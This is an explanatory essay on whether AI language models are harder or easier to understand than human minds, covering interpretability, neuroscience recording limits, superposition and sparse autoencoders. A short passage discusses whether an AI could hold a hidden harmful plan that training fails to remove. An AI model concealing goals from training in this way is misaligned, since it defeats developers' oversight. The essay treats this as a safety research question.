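# Are AI systems harder or easier to understand than human minds?

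## What does it mean to understand a mind?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are huge arrangements of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The people who build a model can read every number inside it, copy it, and run it again on the same sentence, which nobody can do with a human brain. In some respects researchers understand these models far better than they understand people, but they still cannot explain most of what the models do. Meanwhile, people are rarely very surprised by the relatives they live with or the colleagues they work with, because they can guess what those people believe and want without ever looking inside their heads.

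Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, pointed out that scientists know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every unit, the rule that trained it and all its training data, yet a meaningful understanding of how it works "still eludes us". Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that a thing is a black box only relative to something one wants to know, which seems right. A network is completely transparent to anyone who wants to know its parameters. If it still seems opaque, the person studying it wants to know something else, and it helps to specify what.

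### What there is to see in a model

A developer starts with an architecture, which fixes how many layers of units the network has and how they connect. The weights, which are the numbers that determine how strongly the units affect one another, are set more or less at random. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network takes in a stretch of them and computes a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is almost zero when *p* is near 1 and very large when *p* is near 0. The training procedure calculates which way to change each weight to lower the penalty, changes it slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable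 solutions, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types a question, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer uses its weights to recompute those lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights are the same for every user, while the activations depend on the input.

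No engineer chose any particular weight in an AI system. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions, as one does for a plant, and get matrices of billions of numbers whose workings are not obvious. Even *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a method for turning activations into ordinary words, compares activations to the neural activity of a brain and calls both difficult to understand.

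### What there is to see in a person

Psychologists study minds mostly from the outside, by recording which answers people give, how long they take, what mistakes they make, and what they report about themselves. This can reveal a lot. In a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer, students who had to pick the larger of two digits took longer and made slightly more errors when the digits were closer in value. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports at least 15 such regularities in how people compare numbers and no model that explains them all, even though most adults would call the task trivial.

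Neuroscientists can observe activity inside the brain, but only in limited ways. Electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of a limited number of cells. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity and gives one value for a block of tissue containing many cells. The same cell also responds differently from one trial to the next. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), estimating its underlying firing rate from a single trial therefore generally requires powerful statistical models to remove the noise, a problem that AI interpretability researchers do not have. Nobody can measure the strengths of the connections in a living person's brain, which are the closest equivalent to an AI model's weights.

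### Two wrong answers

People use "understanding" to mean at least four things: predicting what a system will do, explaining what causes its behaviour, changing that behaviour reliably, and knowing what one of its states means to the system itself. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* describes grasping a phenomenon in terms close to the first three: making rough predictions without exact calculation, answering a broad range of questions in detail, and being able to intervene. People usually mean the fourth when they say they understand a friend. It need not involve consciousness, since we can ask what a signal stands for inside a system, as opposed to what an observer has named it, whether or not the system feels anything.

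These come apart even in a very small case. Suppose a child says that 4.125 is larger than 4.7 "because 125 > 7". *Processing Probability Information in Nonnumerical Settings*, a study of how teachers diagnose such errors, lists the common misconceptions. Some pupils take the decimal point as a wall between two separate whole numbers. Others ignore the point and compare 4125 with 47. Both get this question wrong in the same way, but a second question should separate them: asked about 2.45 and 1.328, the pupil who ignores the point picks 1.328, since 1328 is more than 245, while the one who sees a wall can get it right, since 2 beats 1. (There are also pupils who think the shorter decimal is always the larger. They get 4.7 and 4.125 right, by luck.)

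With two or three such questions, a teacher can predict the child's next mistakes, get a good idea of what the decimal point means to the child, and know what to correct, all without knowing anything about the child's neurons. Psychologists know somewhat more about the causes. *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children* found that children did worse on pairs like 1.5 and 1.45, where the longer number is smaller. Just after such a pair, they also did worse on pairs where "more digits means larger" gives the correct answer, as if they had suppressed the rule and were slow to use it again. Adolescents and adults presumably know the rule is wrong, but *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* reports that they still need more time when the smaller number is longer.

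A language model can make the same mistake. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model was wrong every time in its official chat format and right every time in a plainer question format. For this question, then, someone can perfectly predict whether the model will be right by looking at the format, and control the result by changing the format, without knowing why the model fails.

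*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way software cuts numbers into tokens. If 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", the model may compare 11 with 9. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the child's idea of the decimal point as a wall between two numbers. But it can't fully explain Llama's error. Llama answers the same question correctly in the other format, where the wording is identical and the numbers are presumably cut the same way, so something about the chat format must matter too.

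*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* looked for that something inside the network. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active "features" out of many, and it altered activations while the model ran. Its subtitle describes a "surgical repair" in the model's attention, the part that carries information from one token to another. A repair of that kind is decent evidence about causes, but the names of the features are weaker evidence. Labels such as "length confusion" and "error blocker" are the researchers' descriptions, and they do not settle what the patterns stand for in the network. In software versions and numbered sections of a book, 9.11 comes after 9.8, and the training text contains plenty of both. Perhaps in the chat format the model treats 9.11 as that kind of label and not as a decimal, but the success and failure rates cannot show whether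 it does. So the teacher understands the meaning well and knows hardly anything about the mechanism, while researchers studying the model are in nearly the opposite position.

### Goal, procedure and mechanism

An explanation can also be complete at one level and missing at another. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the levels of goal, procedure and mechanism, using a cash register as an example. Its goal is to add up prices, and addition is the right operation because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. Its procedure might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, or to do something similar in binary. Its mechanism might be gears or transistors. Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others, since many procedures serve the same goal and many machines can carry out the same procedure. *Multilevel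 Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes studying artificial networks with this kind of framework from neuroscience.

The levels matter because people and models can share a goal but differ at the levels below it. People find it harder to compare numbers that are close together, which suggests that they work with something like quantities on a scale. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) gave the model Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and found that closeness made no significant difference to its errors. When the model added several numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80 per cent of them affected a single digit of the result. A person whose answer was off by exactly 100 would probably have made a mistake in written arithmetic. In the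 model, this pattern suggests that it represents numbers digit by digit. Someone who assumed that the model compares numbers the way people do would therefore mispredict when it fails, even though they were right about its goal.

The word "interpretability" can also mislead. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) distinguishes two uses of it. In AI, it means working out how the parts of a network contribute to its output. Neuroscientists who use a network as a model of the brain want its parts to correspond to something they already recognise, such as a brain area, or a phenomenon like recurrence, where signals feed back into earlier stages. A researcher could therefore trace every step of a network's decision without making the network interpretable in the neuroscientists' sense. The first sense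 is the relevant one for comparing models with people, because a model does not have to resemble a brain for someone to understand it.

### Prediction against understanding

Good prediction does not prove understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network trained on simulated orbits that predicted the movements of planets but did not find the laws that govern them. In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) makes the stronger claim that in parts of neuroscience, scientists have to give up some understanding to gain accuracy.

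Her first case is software that reads a person's or an animal's intended arm movement from cells in the motor cortex. An early method, the population vector, assumes that each cell has a preferred direction and fires most strongly for movement that way. To get the intended movement, add up the preferred directions, each weighted by how fast its cell is firing:

movement ≈ Σ (firing rate of cell *i*) × (preferred direction of cell *i*)

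Chirimuuta takes her test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory is intelligible if a scientist can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An early method for decoding arm movement from the firing of brain cells passes this test. If the "down" cell fires hard and the "left" cell moderately, anyone can work out that the arm is going down and a bit to the left. The method was useful for decades even though its assumptions about the cells are false. Later decoders based on neural networks get users to their targets faster, but no one can state in words the relation they have found between firing and movement. The same happened in vision research. Simple models predicted how cells respond to dots and bars but failed on natural images. Networks trained on recordings of cells handled natural images well, but their makers could not say what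 the cells compute.

Chirimuuta thinks better tools for taking networks apart could not remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the equation hidden in such a network, it would have too many terms for a scientist to see what follows from it. She limits the claim to models of what brain cells compute, though she expects the same trade-off wherever a system has many complicated interactions and scientists want predictions that hold outside the laboratory.

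Crook and Kästner reply that she confuses understanding a model with understanding a phenomenon by means of a model. Neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a network that is hard to understand may still teach them a good deal about it if they work to interpret the network. This seems to me a persuasive defence of neural networks in neuroscience, but it helps less with the present question, because here the network is itself the phenomenon. Running a copy of the network with its full set of weights gives the most accurate prediction available of what it will do, but no understanding. Any account short enough to grasp leaves things out, so we again trade accuracy for understanding. The same trade-off applies to people. Everyday talk of beliefs and desires, like the population vector, is simple, surely wrong in detail, and useful in familiar conditions.

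### Is learning easier to understand than what is learned?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest focusing on how a network learns rather than on the trained network itself. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, but nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than what those rules produce.

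The argument depends on whether what a system does can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No one has found a short list of rules for playing Go at the highest level, because every list leaves out rules that matter. Knowledge of the everyday world is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. No principle generates such facts, so a system has to learn them from the world and store them somehow. The instructions for building a system that learns can be much shorter than a description of what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for human DNA at 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant. The weights of the small Llama model above, at the usual 16 bits each, take up about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits.

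Some trained networks do have a short description. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) recounts how Gonçalves and Welchman traced the weights of a network that judges depth from a pair of images, and found that it works mainly by suppressing false matches between the images, rather than by looking for true ones as one would expect. But that task is narrow, and Lillicrap and Kording allow for short descriptions where the task is simple. A more serious limit on their conjecture is that a learning rule helps to explain why a model trained on text can do arithmetic at all, but not why Llama gets 9.11 wrong in one format and right in another. The conjecture also implies that models are easier to understand in one respect, since engineers wrote their learning rules, while neuroscientists are still trying to find the brain's. Lillicrap and Kording nonetheless leave open the possibility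 that some property of brains, such as a strong division into modules, makes them easier to understand than networks.

### Five yardsticks

"Understanding" covers so much that comparing people and models takes more than one measure. Access is what an investigator can record and alter, how exactly, and how often. Explanation is how far those records support a causal account that a person can follow and that holds up when someone intervenes on the supposed cause. Testing concerns what can be learned from outside, which depends on whether a questionnaire or experiment measures the trait it is meant to measure and whether the result holds once the test is over. Self-report matters most for the question of what a state means to the system, and its value depends on whether the report comes from the state it describes or from something else, such as a habit of saying what people usually say. Prediction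 is how well an outsider can foresee behaviour in situations nobody has tried yet. Investigators can often run a copy of a model to see what it does, which they cannot do with a person, so a harder test of prediction is to foresee the model's behaviour without running a copy.

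## What can researchers do with a neural network that they cannot do with a brain?

In March 2021 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short essay on why his job is so much easier than a neuroscientist's. He lists six advantages and a bonus, and urges researchers to exploit them as ruthlessly as possible, since neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work. Most of his examples come from networks that process images, especially InceptionV1. Only some of these advantages hold just as well for language models, and neuroscientists have also made progress since he wrote.

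### Recording every unit

Anyone who runs a network can save the response of every unit to as many inputs as they like. Olah says it is not unusual to have recordings of how each unit in an image network responds to millions of pictures. The recordings contain no noise, the units do not tire, and a researcher who forgot to record something can go back to the same units. The same is true of a language model, because the computer has to calculate every unit's response to run the model.

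According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no laboratory had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, which is the report's threshold for a whole-brain recording. That included *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. The best recordings covered about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of the brain of a zebrafish larva. In mice, the record was about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. In people, researchers can record single cells only in clinical settings and from very small volumes of tissue.

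These figures somewhat overstate what the recordings capture. Calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they are active, covers the most cells, but it often takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch individual pulses in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time the pulses to the millisecond, but they reach a few thousand cells at most. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal's head is usually held still, so it can't do much of what it normally does. Neurons also influence each other through hundreds of chemical signals, but researchers have sensors for only a few of them. In a language model, by contrast, everything that affects the output passes through numbers that a researcher can save.

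### Wiring and weights

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Olah points out that even with one, a neuroscientist would not know how strong the connections are, or whether a given connection excites or inhibits the next cell. An artificial network's connections and their strengths, called weights, are all in one file, and Olah says that a patient researcher can sometimes read an algorithm directly off the weights.

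Mapping is slow because it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. There are about ten complete maps of the worm. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners published a map of the whole central nervous system of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that worked on the map, estimates in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* that the effort took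 the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

Researchers are much further from a complete map of a mammal's brain. The largest dense map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and people are still checking a small fraction of the neurons. The equivalent human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

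The cost of mapping a complete mouse brain is uncertain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human correction. The correction estimate may be out of date, since better software has reportedly reduced that cost to about the cost of imaging. Storage would still be a problem, because a mouse brain imaged at the required resolution takes up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

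A finished wiring map would still lack the equivalent of weights. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and very few datasets combine the wiring and the activity of the same animal. The worm is a good test of how much this matters. Scientists have had its wiring for decades and have recorded and stimulated single cells throughout its nervous system, as The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes. They have also been trying to simulate it for over 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, and the simulations now reproduce some basic behaviours. By contrast, anyone who copies a language model's weights and code has a working model straight away. Working out what algorithm those billions of weights implement is much harder than copying them, as the next section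 explains.

### Shared weights and inputs made to order

Olah thought people underrated his third advantage, which is that many units in a neural network share the same weights. An image network has to detect the same edge anywhere in a picture, so designers make many of its units shifted copies of each other. Anyone who understands one copy understands them all. In the early layers of image networks, this often cuts the number of different units by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the corresponding layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, have about 1,000 distinct units, so a few people can look at every one.

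That saving was in image networks. Language models also share weights in one sense, since each layer applies the same weights to every token. But the small Llama model that got the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong still has about eight billion weights, with the shared ones counted once.

The fourth advantage, feature visualisation, deals with a problem that Olah considers one of the thorniest in the field. Suppose a unit responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a dog's head, or only an ear, or the way fur parts, or something that has nothing to do with dogs but often appears in pictures of them. To find out, a researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how to change each pixel so that the unit responds more strongly, makes the change and repeats. Whatever emerges is there because it made the unit respond. If the result is a complete dog's head with the ears in the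 right place, the unit detects heads, and if it is just an eye, the unit probably responds mainly to eyes. (Researchers usually add constraints to keep the picture from looking like static, and have to be careful that the constraints did not produce the dog.)

Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to predict a brain cell's responses, then designing images that excite the artificial version. Olah finds this interesting but doubts that it shows causes as clearly, because an image could contain things that excite the artificial version but aren't needed to excite the real cell.

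The technique is awkward for language models too. Researchers can't improve a sentence in tiny steps, as they can an image by making a pixel slightly brighter, because no word is a small step from "dog" towards "cat". Instead, they usually search a large body of text for the passages that most activate a unit or feature. This brings back the original difficulty, since those passages may have several things in common. Researchers can at least write thousands of new sentences that separate the possibilities and test them all in an afternoon.

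### Changing the network, and sharing it

Neuroscientists can test causes in a brain with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. In an artificial network, researchers can set any unit to any value and change single weights just as easily. Olah's essay describes how Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off particular units, and how Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing network blind to one kind of enemy while preserving its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues went further by rebuilding a large part of a network by hand and splicing it into the original.

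Researchers can alter chosen activations inside a language model and see how its answers change. In 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude in which researchers had turned up the pattern of activations for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it steered every conversation back to the bridge. *Reading Made-Up Minds* reports an experiment on how models keep track of beliefs. A capable model told that Anna believes a red cup is blue will answer "blue" when asked about her belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The experiment tested whether the model does this by storing two colours, each labelled with whose view it is. Altering the activations that hold the colour shifted answers about reality as much as answers about Anna's belief, which suggests that the stored colour has no such label. Altering a different, small set of activations, at the point where the question comes,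 switched the answer between belief and reality without changing the stored colour.

One researcher reports the same arrangement in several families of models, a result that others should replicate. Psychologists could not attempt this experiment on a child. They have to ask the child about Anna and infer from the answer how the child reached it.

The sixth advantage Olah lists is that many laboratories can study the identical network. He and his collaborators all know that the unit labelled 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and he can recognise some units by eye when a colleague elsewhere posts a picture made with them. Later researchers can build on thousands of such findings. In neuroscience, no two animals share the same cell, and a researcher who finds an interesting one soon loses it because the probe has to come out, the animal dies or the cell changes.

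Brain maps differ even within a species. Scientific American reports that the female fly mapped in 2024 had almost twice as many neurons in the mushroom body, a structure involved in smell, as the fly used for an earlier partial map. Davi Bock, one of the scientists who compared them, thinks the earlier fly may have starved while growing. Researchers can share language models with published weights as easily as they could share InceptionV1, so they can check each other's claims on exactly the same network.

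### What Olah told the neuroscientists

In 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video link to Cosyne, a conference in Lisbon that drew 1,366 people from computational neuroscience and related fields. He asked the organisers not to post it online, so what follows relies on an attendee's notes in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah said the moment was too important for an ordinary talk and that people had "two to three years" to influence how AI turns out. His stated fears included AI systems that don't do what their makers intend, new weapons, and authoritarian governments made possible by AI.

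Olah also argued against two common dismissals of language models. The first is that they merely predict text. He answered that at some point a system can't predict any better without some understanding, much as a machine built to stay in the air longer and longer will eventually have to fly. The second is that progress comes from mere engineering. He replied that evolution was endless tinkering too, and it built brains. He then described research on patterns of activations that correspond to emotions, and asked the audience for help. He said that brains and language models both have neurons and the models are easier to study, so if scientists can't work out the models, they probably can't work out the brain.

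The attendee accepted the technical part and added that researchers can freeze a model, reset its weights, and run far more tests on it than even the most motivated graduate student could run on a mouse. But the audience apparently disliked the talk, and applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee thought Olah had misjudged his listeners, because many scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems have already left for AI, and those who stayed want to know about animals.

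Olah's last inference is reasonable but not certain. Better access makes models easier to study, but brains could still turn out to be simpler in some other way, as Lillicrap and Kording allowed.

### One application, two names

Of all these differences, the ability to rerun a model exactly may matter most to someone who cares about behaviour rather than circuits. For example, to test whether employers treat job applicants differently because of their names, researchers send out made-up applications that differ only in the name and count the callbacks. They can't show one employer the same application twice, because the employer would remember the first one, so they compare averages across many employers.

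Suppose employers call back 10 per cent of applicants with one name and 7 per cent with another. The study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap (its power), and should raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when there is no gap (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of applications per name is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

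The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The square bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The denominator is the gap squared, so halving the gap requires about four times as many applications. This study needs about 2,700 in all, and each takes up some employer's time.

A researcher studying a model that screens applications can change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. If the weights are available, the researcher can also see the probability the model gives each answer, not just a yes or a no. If the probability of "invite" drops from 0.10 to 0.07, the name caused the drop on that application. *Reading Made-Up Minds* calls this a stronger experiment than any ever run on the human systems that such models stand in for, and the researcher can repeat it each time the developer tries to fix the problem.

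But the result covers one application. The same name might make no difference for a nurse and help an accountant, and the effect might change if the employer's instructions to the model had different wording. To claim that the model disfavours the name in general, the researcher needs a sample of applications like the ones it will really see, and the size of the sample depends on how much the effect varies among them. The formula for an average difference is similar:

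n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (average difference)²

If the average difference between the two names is 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 90 applications are enough to detect it, each run under both names. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it takes nearly 800. A model can still process that many easily, but researchers cannot generalize from one application just because they can rerun it exactly. A claim about women or an ethnic group also requires many names, since any single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

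Exact reruns also depend on the model staying the same. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that resetting an AI's memory makes experiments perfectly reproducible for today's language models, whose weights stay fixed. But people's brains change, and so would an AI system that kept learning on the job. Byrnes argues that once such a system had read the morning newspaper, earlier experiments on it would be open to question. This seems right, but researchers could still give a hundred copies of the system different newspapers and measure how much they diverge, which nobody can do with a person.

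### Are models "white boxes"?

Some people conclude from this access that models are not mysterious in the way people are. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, calls brains black boxes and artificial networks white boxes. Parents have to shape a child with rewards, punishments and good examples, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. By contrast, developers have "full read-write access" to a network's internals and can analyse and change them "at essentially no cost".

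Belrose's main example is backpropagation, the calculation that guides each change to the weights in training. It works for any measure of performance the developer chooses, and nobody can do anything like it to a brain. Belrose also thinks it is almost impossible to fool. If an AI system were secretly planning to kill someone, the calculation would include that plan, and training would probably remove it because it wouldn't help the system get better ratings from people.

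Critics reply that having the numbers is very different from understanding them. The numbers have no labels to show what each one is for. Byrnes says it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, aeroplane designers can soon work out why a plane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, and Linux programmers can often explain an oddity in minutes. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside, and adds that slow progress in interpretability research undermines the hope that the weights offer.

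A compiled computer program, the version that a machine runs, looks like meaningless numbers, just as a neural network's weights do, yet engineers have tools that recover much of its logic. *Reading Made-Up Minds* uses this comparison to argue that people have confused being unable to write the weights by hand with being unable to understand them. The point is fair, but a compiled program began as code that a person wrote and could read, and a trained network did not.

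Byrnes wants everyone to drop the terms "black box" and "white box", because different fields use them differently. He wants people to accept instead that researchers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain, but may still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. Belrose's case is strongest as a claim about changing a network's behaviour, which developers do all the time without knowing how the network produces that behaviour.

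The argument about secret plans is weaker. Backpropagation measures how each weight affects the score, so it would not correct a plan that never affects the score during training. Belrose also relies on the claim that training strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well. A developer would want to test that claim on the model in question before trusting it.

### Who may experiment, and on what

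Most researchers don't have the access Belrose describes to the best models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, partly to protect their business and partly because someone with the weights could train the safeguards away. Outsiders normally send text and get text back. They can run the experiment with two names by asking many times and counting the answers, but they usually can't record activations or switch off a unit, as a neuroscientist can with neurons in a mouse. The company may also change the model from one week to the next, and its terms of use can rule out some tests. So when outside researchers study the inside of a network, they mostly use models with published weights, such as Llama, and have to hope that the results apply to more widely used models.

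Olah also listed an ethical advantage as a bonus. He cares intensely about animals, and although he accepts that research can justify some suffering, he was glad not to have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of each experiment. He also mentioned the practical benefit of not needing approval from an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects. Researchers routinely record a network's activity or delete parts of it out of curiosity, but no review board would let them put electrodes in a healthy person's brain for that reason, let alone remove part of it.

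In 2021 Olah had already added in brackets that people should think critically about whether artificial networks might someday deserve moral consideration. By the Cosyne keynote, that possibility was on his list of fears. Nobody has shown that any model can suffer, but if one could, the features that make models convenient to study would make the problem worse. A researcher who wants to see how a model reacts to threats can run the same threatening scene a million times, on copies that remember nothing of earlier runs, and no committee has to approve it. Researchers who took the possibility seriously would have to make the judgement that Olah was glad to avoid, and they might still decide that the experiment was worth doing, as people who work with mice often do.

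## Why has full access not brought full understanding?

Many neuroscientists think that they mainly lack data, and that enough recordings would show them how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the one that ran the Apple I and the Atari games console.

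### A chip studied like a brain

The chip has 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. Engineers had photographed it under a microscope, traced every connection and built a simulation that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these games as three kinds of behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which is roughly the access Olah has to an artificial network. They also knew what a correct explanation looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, does arithmetic on numbers in small stores called registers, and repeats.

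"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip that ran three video games. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. Each transistor was then disabled in turn to see whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200, and stopped only one in 186. A neuroscientist might conclude that the transistors needed only by Donkey Kong are "Donkey Kong transistors". But these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, which one game presumably needs while it starts up and the others don't.

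The recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond most to particular stimuli, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity across patches of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others. Jonas and Kording also compressed all 3,510 recordings into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but identifying them doesn't reveal what the chip computes.

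The study is good evidence that these methods can produce respectable-looking results, similar to those from real brains, without explaining how the system works. It doesn't show that neuroscientists couldn't understand the chip. Jonas and Kording recorded only the first seconds of each game, and they think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could also have looked for one.

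It also doesn't show that the same methods do equally badly on brains and language models. The neuroscientist vigji, in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, says that engineers design computers in separate layers so that people who write games can ignore transistors. There is therefore no reason for a transistor's activity to have much to do with a game like Donkey Kong. Brains develop through gradual adjustments to the whole system, as artificial networks do in training, and vigji thinks this ties their internal states more closely to things in the world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and have erased particular memories in animals. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a computer with a broken part also tends either to crash or to run normally, while interfering with neurons is more likely to change behaviour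 subtly.

This is a good reply, since similar methods did find the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. But finding a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston doesn't explain how the brain recognises her, and Jonas and Kording would presumably say that finding the bridge pattern doesn't explain how Claude recognises the bridge.

### More features than units

A language model presents a problem that the chip doesn't, because its units often respond to several unrelated things. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns as directions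 almost at right angles to each other.

Suppose a network has only two units but has to keep track of three features: whether a text is about dogs, whether it is about law, and whether it is in French. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

dogs = (1, 0)  law = (−0.5, 0.87)  French = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If the text is only about dogs, the activations are (1, 0), and the reading for dogs is 1. The readings for law and French are both −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. Both should be 0, but the network can correct this by treating negative readings as 0. If the text is about dogs and law, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations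 cancel out to (0, 0), and all three features read 0. So this storage method works only if few features are present at once.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for features. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A billion random directions would be very unlikely to include two with a cosine above 0.1. The errors from these small overlaps still add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength, the typical error in reading one feature is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which a network can probably tolerate. If 10,000 are active, the error is about 1, as large as the feature itself.

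If models do work this way, recording every unit doesn't tell researchers which features are active. There are infinitely many ways to write 10,000 activations as a sum of a million possible directions. To find the right one, researchers have to discover the directions and assume that only a few features are active at a time.

### Separating the features

In 2023 and 2024 many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do this. The idea came partly from research on vision in the 1990s, which looked for ways to describe images with a few active elements out of many. The autoencoder takes a model's activations, x, and turns them into a long list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them all up to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

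‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, or how far the result is from the original activations. The second part is a penalty for using features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ. If λ is too low, the autoencoder uses many features at once and they are hard to interpret. If it is too high, the reconstruction leaves out too much. The formula does not measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that the features that minimize it will also be the concepts the model uses.

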